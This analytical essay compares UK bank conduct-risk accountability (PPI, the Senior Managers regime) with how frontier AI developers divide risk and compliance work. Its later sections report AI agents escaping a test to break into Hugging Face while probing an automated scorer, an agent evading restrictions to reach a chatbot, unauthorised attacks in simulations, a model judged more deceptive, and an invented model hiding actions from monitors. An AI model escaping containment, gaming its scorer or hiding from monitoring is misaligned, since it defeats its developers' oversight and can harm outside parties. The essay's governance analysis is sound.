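Managing conduct risk takes both knowledge of the rules and judgement about harm. A risk analyst might notice that few customers ever claim on their payment protection insurance (PPI), but not know whether the regulator would call the sales unfair or what the bank owes customers who have already bought it. A compliance officer would know both, but might never ask for the claims data.

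The FCA has since turned part of this judgement into a rule. Its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that ignores signs of harm may therefore be breaking a rule even if its leaflets are accurate.

Banks have put conduct risk under compliance, under the CRO, or in a department that covers both. The article *Three lines of defence* quotes the view that conduct is "more a business model and cultural challenge" and belongs in the first line. PPI supports this view, since the business designed the product and set the sales targets. But the business also profited from PPI, so someone independent still had to look at what customers were getting.

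### What the parliamentary commission found

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, weeks after Barclays was fined for manipulating LIBOR. The commission reported a year later that an "accountability firewall" had protected senior bankers from being held responsible for misconduct by their staff. Executives knew that regulators could not punish them for what they had not seen, which gave them a reason not to look for misconduct.

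In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), a member of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called executives' claims of ignorance the "Macavity defence", after T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime. Executives who could not claim ignorance said that everyone had taken part in the decision. The commission named this excuse after *Murder on the Orient Express*, in which the suspects commit the murder together.

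People already needed the regulator's approval before they took important jobs in banks. But the commission thought this system gave a "largely illusory impression" of control, because nobody had written down what each person was responsible for. The three lines model had blurred responsibilities further.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted banks to assign every key activity and every key risk to a senior individual, who would formally accept it. Committees could still make decisions and managers could delegate tasks, but one person would remain responsible, since "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Commission also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit each to have a direct line to the board.

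### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

Parliament adopted most of this, and the new regime has applied to banks since March 2016. It later expanded to most other financial firms. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness.

National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) summarises the regime's three parts. Regulators must approve the most senior managers before they start work. Firms must check and certify every year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Almost all staff must also follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity.

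Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of these responsibilities, similar to the one EU law now requires. The regulators list the chief risk role and the compliance oversight role separately. The chief risk officer manages the bank's overall risk controls, while the person with compliance oversight is responsible for the compliance function and reports to the board on it. One person can hold more than one role, so the same person could hold both.

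Under what the law calls the duty of responsibility, a regulator can punish a senior manager if it proves three things:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened;
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach or stop it.

The commission had wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament passed a version of this requirement in 2013, but replaced it in 2016 before it took effect. Supporters argued that the manager knows best what he did. Opponents thought it unfair to presume a person guilty because his employer had broken a rule.

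Under the first condition, a manager whose product harms customers without breaking any requirement cannot be held liable under the duty. This limit matters less in practice because the regulators' principles are broad. The FCA requires firms to treat customers fairly or deliver good outcomes, and the PRA requires banks to act prudently and manage their risks effectively. A reckless but otherwise lawful lending strategy could breach the PRA's principles, although the regulator would have to show that it was more than a bad guess.

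### Tracing a mis-selling failure

Suppose a bank charges £15 a month for a current account whose main benefit is travel insurance. The insurer doesn't cover anyone over 70. The bank signs up 2,000 customers a week for 50 weeks, and 10% of them are over 70. By the end of the year, 10,000 people are each paying £180 a year, or £1.8 million in total, for insurance they can't use.

The bank has broken the FCA's rules, which require it to take reasonable steps to check whether a customer could claim. The regulator would then read the statements of responsibilities and ask what each person knew and did.

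In week 10, compliance staff listen to 300 sales calls and find that 30 of the customers were over 70. The head of compliance emails the head of retail banking, who asks for more data and leaves the sales bonus in place. The chief risk officer is responsible for the bank's conduct risk framework. He rates the account green in his monthly report because it has cost the bank nothing, although the insurer has begun refusing about 90 claims a month.

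| Senior manager | Responsible for | What the regulator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail banking | Designing and selling the account | Why did sales continue after week 10? |
| Head of compliance | Monitoring sales and escalating breaches | What did she do when the sales didn't stop? |
| CRO | The framework for measuring conduct risk | Why did the report leave out refused claims? |

The head of retail banking has the weakest defence. Of the 10,000 customers, 8,000 signed up after the warning, so most of the harm comes from failing to stop the breach rather than failing to foresee it. She could have told staff to ask each customer's age.

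The head of compliance did well to find the problem, and her email is evidence of a reasonable step. If she told the chief executive in week 12, she has probably done enough. If she didn't mention it again until her annual report to the board, 36 weeks after the email, a regulator could reasonably say that she knew about the problem while another 7,200 people bought the account.

The case against the CRO is the hardest to judge. Nobody sent him the results of the 300 calls, and a regulator should not expect him to examine every product. But it was his job to write the conduct risk framework, and a framework that counts only the bank's losses can't detect this kind of harm. If he had proposed counting refused claims and the chief executive had rejected the idea to save money, the regulator would have to consider the chief executive's conduct too.

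Naming the two second-line roles separately helps with accountability, because a chief risk officer whose statement of responsibilities includes the conduct risk framework can't claim that conduct was compliance's job. It would help much less if neither role's statement mentioned conduct risk.

### Has the regime changed anything?

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and a large majority of the firms it surveyed said that it had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, since few managers would criticise the regime to the regulator that approves them. However, Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a law-firm commentary from May 2026, also reports that people generally regard the regime as a good way to define responsibilities and improve governance.

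According to the same commentary, regulators had brought no cases under the duty of responsibility in ten years. They have punished a few senior managers under the conduct rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, about £82,000 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

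Regulators kept fining banks for breaking requirements throughout those years, so the absence of cases probably doesn't mean that managers are behaving better. It is more likely that regulators have struggled to prove who was responsible and what that person should have done, which the statements of responsibilities were supposed to make easier.

Critics also say that managers respond by creating records to protect themselves. In the travel insurance example, the head of compliance might write her email mainly so that she can produce it later. A bank could end up with thorough records of people's concerns about sales that nobody stopped.

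But once the head of retail banking has read a dated warning, she can no longer say that she didn't know. The email doesn't protect its sender for long either, because the sender's duty is to take reasonable steps, and sending the same warning every week while sales continue is hard to call reasonable. The criticism is fairer about the burden of keeping these files, which falls on everyone, including the large majority of managers whom no regulator will ever investigate.

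Australia has a similar regime with a stronger link to pay. It began with the largest banks in 2018. A broader law replaced it for banks in March 2024 and has covered insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Australian law also lists risk controls and the compliance function as separate responsibilities. Executives register with the regulators but don't need advance approval. Firms must generally hold back at least 40% of an executive's bonus for four years, and reduce it if the executive fails in their duties under the law.

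Australian banks must also name an executive responsible for each product, from its design to any compensation for customers. That rule would have been useful for PPI, where those who designed the policies, those who sold them and those who handled the complaints could each blame someone else.

### The British reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government said it wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden. The first changes, which took effect in April 2026, were modest. For example, firms now have up to six months to tell regulators about changes to their statements of responsibilities, according to Mondaq.

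The proposals that the FCA and PRA published on 22 October 2026 go much further. They would abolish the annual certification of staff and the requirement to obtain regulatory references for them from previous employers. Firms would still have to employ honest and competent people. Banks would keep their statements of responsibilities up to date but send them to regulators only on request.

For some senior roles, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of asking for approval. The PRA estimates that it would receive around 43% fewer applications, according to the Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Under the PRA's proposals, notification would be enough for the heads of internal audit and of key business areas and for the chair of the board's risk committee, but the CRO would still need approval. In the National Law Review's summary, neither regulator's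 list of roles that would change includes the compliance oversight role.

In the travel insurance example, regulators would still vet the CRO in advance but might not vet the head of retail banking, who had the most power to stop the sales. She would still owe the duty of responsibility, but no regulator has yet enforced that duty, so whether it is enough depends on how seriously managers take it.

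The regulators estimate that the changes would save firms about £2 billion over ten years. They also recognise that a lighter burden may bring more risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026). Ending compulsory references could make it easier for a sales manager who leaves one bank under suspicion to join another. Ending the annual certificates would matter less if firms were mostly renewing them as a formality, and Mondaq reports that industry complaints focused on that part of the regime.

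Campaigners opposed the reforms from the start. Transparency Task Force's *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025) argued that Parliament should strengthen the regime, because before it existed no senior figure had answered for the failures at banks such as HBOS. This slightly overstates the case, because the FSA had fined and banned HBOS's head of corporate lending in 2012, but he was an exception. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had also warned that reforms made after a crisis tend to weaken as memories fade.

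The consultations close on 22 January 2027. The regulators hope to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament passes the necessary bill in time.

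## How AI developers divide compliance and risk work, 2023 to 2026

British law requires banks to record which executive is responsible for each risk. No such law existed for frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind when they began to worry that their models might help someone build a weapon, so they wrote their own policies. California's law on frontier developers covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

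A developer's own policy, called a safety framework, lists the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and describes the safeguards that each threshold calls for. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for an invented developer, with sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with a "High" capability. If a model reaches "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development.

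These thresholds are much like a bank's risk limits, except that they are based on what a model can do instead of what the company could lose. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

### Three lines for an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) proposed that AI companies borrow the three lines model from banks and other industries. He was mainly interested in preventing harm to society rather than losses to the company.

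In Schuett's version of the three lines model, the research and product teams are the first line and answer to the chief scientific or technology officer for their risks. The second line has a risk management team under a chief risk officer and a legal and compliance team under its own head. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board. Schuett treats the split within the second line as typical and doesn't argue for it. He says the legal and compliance team belongs in the first line if it makes decisions instead of only giving advice.

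Schuett found no public sign that any leading developer had adopted the model. The big technology companies had risk teams, but mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation. Smaller laboratories usually had no risk team, although OpenAI had just set up a Preparedness team. Many developers had safety, ethics and policy teams, but he advised against making them the second line, because their staff rarely thought of risk management as their job.

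Schuett argues for the three lines model partly because it can help find gaps between teams. For example, one team might test each AI model before release, while another protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves. Neither team looks at what the company's own engineers could do with an unreleased version. An internal auditor who compared the two teams' duties could find that gap. But Schuett acknowledges that he found no good study showing that the three lines reduce risk in any industry.

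Two years later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still reported little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers followed their frameworks. Developers did hire outsiders, but to test particular models. The paper compares audits of the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and governance, including who can stop a release.

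Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major release roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would find about three new models since the last visit. Governance changes more slowly and is cheaper to audit. However, an auditor who confirms that the proper committee approved a model may still not know whether the decision was sound.

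### Who decides at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing models.

They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Both have to approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

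The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models, and receives reports of violations. A bank would divide this work between the CRO and the head of compliance. The policy doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, or whether the company needs the board's approval to remove them.

In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, its responsible scaling officer as well. The chief technology officer had held the post before him. Schuett's chart puts both executives at the top of the first line. A bank supervisor would object if the head of trading also served as chief risk officer. Anthropic could reply that few people understand the models well enough to judge them, and that most of those people build them. Banks had a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when the best risk managers had often trained as traders.

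The policy has some protections against this concentration of duties. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, or to a director if the report is about the officer. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might find that a risk report was late but wouldn't check whether it was wrong.

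A separate external review covers the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports. The company must commission one if a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for one at any time.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. In April 2025, it explained that its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are good enough and makes recommendations, while the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, sits above both, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release. This structure is close to that of a bank in which the CRO advises the executives and a board committee oversees them both.

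OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a looser arrangement. Each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open how often that happens.

It is also unclear who now does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, the company was also rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

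| Job | Large bank | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger | Risk management | In-house experts | Preparedness team, though its status is disputed |
| Judge the safeguards | Risk management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides |
| Delay a release | Executives, CRO or board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership or the directors' safety committee |
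| Check that the company followed its own rules | Compliance, then internal audit | Responsible Scaling Officer, and an outside firm about once a year | Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework |

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 names three councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, that may approve the company's response when a model approaches a threshold. It doesn't specify which council decides in a given case. Microsoft's framework from the same month leaves the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance. The framework is also subject to the company's existing internal audit and board oversight, so Microsoft at least had a third line available.

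### What compliance staff can now test

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the bill. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

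The law turns the developer's own judgement into a rule. Suppose a developer's safety staff decide that a model's safeguards should block at least 99% of dangerous requests in testing. If the company puts that threshold in its published framework and then releases a model that blocks 98%, it has broken the law, even if 98% would have been safe enough.

This gives compliance staff a number to check, so an officer who knows no biology can compare 98 with 99 and object to the release. A compliance colleague able to make that kind of objection could have helped JPMorgan's risk officers in 2012.

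The company also chooses the wording of the promises its compliance officer checks, which is a weakness. If it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the officer has almost nothing to test. A law that punishes broken promises therefore gives developers a reason to make their promises vaguer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by writing a second document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go further than the law requires. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California and EU law, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

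The two companies have therefore separated compliance from risk management in their documents, though not necessarily in their staffing. One benefit is that a company can set itself an ambitious goal without being fined for missing it. But the promises that regulators can enforce may then be the less demanding ones. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it also didn't say who inside the company checks that staff follow it.

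### What the laws say about internal roles

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the banks' model. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Commitment 8 asks signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing the largest risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and providing assurance that the whole process works.

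A developer can meet the code's requirement by giving oversight to a board committee and responsibility for the risks to executives such as the head of research. An executive such as a chief risk officer would monitor the risks, and must not also run research or product development. Anthropic would have trouble meeting that condition if it relied on a chief science officer to do the monitoring. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets developers choose whether their own auditors or outsiders provide assurance. The code doesn't require separate heads of risk and compliance.

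The American laws leave more to the company. Under California's SB 53, a developer must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework, but can choose which officers do the work. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It puts the office that oversees developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. Illinois also has an audit law, which should give developers more reason to build the kind of audit function that Gomez and colleagues describe.

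In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

OpenAI linked the accord to agreements it signed in November with four outside evaluators (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This resembles the independent review of a bank's VaR model. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. These evaluations mostly check the company's judgement of risk, whereas a compliance review would check whether the company did what its framework promised.

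California sued OpenAI in the same week. The state's attorney general complained of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which again criticises the company's judgement more than its paperwork.

### How Anthropic rewrote its own rule

A developer can also deal with a difficult rule by changing it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of its policy in a few ways, which Anthropic (2026) still lists. For example, the company had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because the company thought rushing made the tests worse.

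That was probably sensible, and three days did little harm. Another shortfall on the list could have mattered more. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a tester who allows one attempt could greatly underestimate the danger. Anthropic reported both problems and judged that all the breaches on its list posed minimal risk.

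Anthropic made a much larger revision on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the policy. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of such a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic had decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

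Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. It also dropped the commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The old policy had required protection against theft by foreign governments for more capable models, but the new version made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

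Anthropic's change resembles JPMorgan's change of VaR model in its timing. But JPMorgan's new VaR figure was wrong, while Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, and had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

Anthropic's main reason for the revision was competition. It argued that the world might be less safe if it paused while less careful companies carried on. Williams and Freund describe a second reason, which bankers would recognise. When crossing a threshold is very expensive, the people who measure it have an incentive not to find that the company has crossed it. Both researchers disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the old policy had an escape clause and they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that Anthropic is "grading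 its own homework".

Their point about incentives is a good argument for honest risk assessment, but a weaker one for letting the company loosen the rule, because any limit worth having becomes hard to keep at some point. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether to go ahead with a model, also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes and only has to consult the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, though most of the later changes were small and one gave the trust more power over external reviews.

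SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the February revision. Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments into the separate compliance framework, and a developer can change even a compliance framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic was right to say, when it welcomed the law, that companies could no longer abandon such commitments "quietly". But a safety framework that the company itself can rewrite is still closer to a bank's risk limit than to a law, even when the law punishes the company for breaking it.

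## Whether the division fits AI hazards that no rule covers

The argument that AI developers should copy the banks, and separate compliance from risk management, has four premises:

1. Compliance staff need a rule to test a decision against.
2. Some hazards of frontier AI have no rule.
3. Somebody therefore has to judge whether those hazards are acceptable.
4. That person must be independent both of the people who build the models and of the people who check the rules.

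The first premise is mostly true. A compliance officer can stretch a broad principle, such as treating customers fairly, to cover a hazard that no specific rule addresses, but no compliance officer at UBS had grounds to object to AAA securities.

The second is true for now, partly by design. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the state's law sets no particular standards for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this on the grounds that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but leave people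 exposed if they wait.

The third premise follows from the first two. If a company assigns nobody to judge a hazard that no rule covers, the researcher who wants to run the experiment will judge it by default.

The fourth premise is that risk staff should be independent of both the builders and the rule-checkers. Independence from the builders has good support, because the case of JPMorgan's credit traders showed the danger of risk officers feeling that they answer to the people they oversee. The evidence for separating risk staff from the rule-checkers is much weaker, and the Basel Committee lets banks house the two staffs together. The best reason to separate them is that legal duties come with deadlines and fines, while hazards that no rule covers have neither, so a busy team will deal with the legal duties first. But a company could protect some people's time for those hazards without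 creating a second department.

### Measuring something that has hardly ever happened

A bank can compare its VaR with about 250 trading results a year, but AI developers have no similar data for the worst outcomes. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that no relevant historical data exists on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model.

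Other dangerous industries set their limits as probabilities. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Suppose a developer adopted the same limit for the risk that one model causes a catastrophe in a year, and wanted to show from experience that the model met it. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of no catastrophe in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was within the limit. With ten models in use, that would take about 3,000 years, and the models change every few months.

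Ziosi and colleagues object that developers' capability thresholds, the usual substitute, leave out circumstances such as who might attack and how well defended the targets are. They also describe the growing use of "marginal risk", which measures only how much danger a developer's model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. If each release is 10% more dangerous than the one before it, every developer can call its increase small, but after ten releases the danger is 2.6 times its original level.

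However, banks had excellent records only of ordinary daily losses. Their records of the events that ruined them, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, were very poor. Smaller failures by AI models also happen often enough to be counted. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before OpenAI released it, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for an earlier model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

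Such a figure still needs careful reading. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. In a separate test, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. A risk officer would have to know whether the company's own researchers were using that set-up.

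The lack of data is a serious objection to copying a bank's value-at-risk limits, but only a weak one to having someone judge the risk, because a hazard that nobody can measure is also hard to write a rule about. A bank's chief risk officer can show the chief executive a number that is over the limit, while an AI developer's may have only an informed worry when arguing to delay a release. With less evidence to persuade people, the developer's risk officer would need more formal power to block decisions than a bank's does.

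### When other people bear the loss

A bank can work out its risk capacity from its own capital. That method fails when most of the harm falls on others.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and removes a 1% annual chance of $2 billion of damage to people outside the company. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguard saves it an expected $2 million a year, and a risk officer who counts only the company's losses will reject it.

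Part of the remedy is to count everyone's losses, as banks eventually had to do for conduct risk. Developers' safety frameworks already start from harm to society, so on this point developers are ahead of where banks were in 2005.

It is harder to say who may accept the remaining risk. A bank's directors can risk shareholders' money because the shareholders chose to invest it. The people whom a dangerous model might hurt made no such choice. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents are tolerable. A developer's risk function can estimate the danger and argue for stopping, but its board has a much weaker claim than a bank's to accept that danger. Reorganising the company won't fix this, and the objection will stand until a regulator sets a limit.

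### Expertise, gaps and supervision

The people who understand a model best are usually the ones building it, so an independent reviewer may know too little to be useful. The review of the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, suggests that outsiders can learn enough if they get the right records. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's agents. Most press accounts had assumed that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

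The reviewers did this afterwards, with OpenAI's help, and spotting a problem while it is happening is much harder. Still, their work suggests that access to records matters more than being based in the research department.

A developer can also recruit its reviewers from its builders, as banks recruited risk managers from trading floors. It then has to decide how to pay them, a problem Mullins raised in 1993. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A safety officer who holds a lot of those shares loses money if she delays an important model.

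Another objection is that each function may assume the other is dealing with a problem. This is a real danger, as HSBC's American and Mexican staff showed. The usual answer is to name one owner for each hazard, as British banks must. But a hazard that nobody has thought of won't be on anyone's list, so somebody also needs to be responsible for hazards that haven't been assigned.

Finally, a supervisor backs a bank's CRO. An executive who overrules her knows that an examiner may read her memo, whereas executives at a developer may expect nobody outside the company to read a similar one. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a campaign group that wants stricter rules, points out that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. The state relies on the press, whistleblowers and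 the attorney general's suspicions.

Supervisors are not a complete answer either, since Silicon Valley Bank's were slow. Developers now have some reason to expect outsiders to read their internal documents. After the July intrusion, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That may make executives more careful about overruling a written warning, but it may also make their staff more cautious about putting warnings in writing.

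### The July intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No California rule required OpenAI to report the incident. A state official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. California's law covers a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls only if this happens outside testing, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

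OpenAI's own restrictions applied here, although this looks like a hazard without a rule. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and an internal team noticed some of them using it in late May. Somebody who knew nothing about AI could have recorded that as a breach and asked who was fixing it.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week. About a week after that, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

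Either a compliance officer or a risk officer could have foreseen this. The compliance officer would have had the May breach as a warning, and the risk officer could have asked what agents might do if they could reach both the internet and each other. Neither would have been difficult, but someone had to show the May and June warnings to the people who made the decision in July. The on-call staff apparently had the authority to stop the test in June, since they decided not to.

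Most of what is publicly known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be believable, but it doesn't explain why the team that saw the problem in May failed to get it fixed.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also centralising its response to incidents, according to its technical report.

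The 30-minute rule replaces a judgement with a time limit that a compliance officer can check. On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was in the most severe category and staff couldn't dismiss it, they may have missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. But they may have paused the agent itself much sooner than the run. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but a compliance officer could find out from the logs in an afternoon.

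OpenAI had tightened its requirements before the September escape. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra*. The escape shows that a company can meet all of its own requirements and still miss a hazard.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also asked the state to require developers by law to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security. If legislators agree, a developer that leaves a test unmonitored will be breaking the law, and compliance staff will have a rule to enforce. Risk staff therefore have to deal with a hazard while it is new, and compliance staff take over part of the work once an accident has shown what the rule should be.

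### The model OpenAI held back

In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. California's law sets no minimum standard for how obedient or truthful a model must be, so the only standard was OpenAI's own.

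OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original newspaper report didn't identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It was better at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described the decision to scrap the launch as a trade-off, which suggests that somebody weighed the safety results against the improved persistence and didn't decide from a score alone.

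According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company had already introduced a formal check of this kind for that model: an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. If OpenAI set a written pass mark for GPT-6.1 in advance, a compliance officer could have confirmed that the model failed. Otherwise, only people who understood the tests could have made the case against release. OpenAI's leadership has the final say, so it could have released the model anyway.

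This case counts against the argument for copying banks, because a safety team inside the company found the problem and the company acted on it without a bank-style chief risk officer. But it is only one case, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining its agents' break-ins, several states were investigating, and it had just paused training of its most capable models. Executives find it easier to listen to a safety team under that kind of pressure, so it would be stronger evidence if the same team stopped a profitable release in a quiet year.

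### A late report

In the third case, which is invented, a model that customers already use has been hiding some of its actions from the developer's monitoring software. On 3 March the safety staff conclude that this significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe. California allows 15 days from discovery for reporting, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so the report is due by 18 March. The engineers spend 12 days repairing the fault and tell the compliance department on 15 March. The lawyers spend a week on the wording, and the company files on 22 March, four days late.

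The rule was clear. A compliance officer could have prevented the breach only if the safety staff had told her on the first day.

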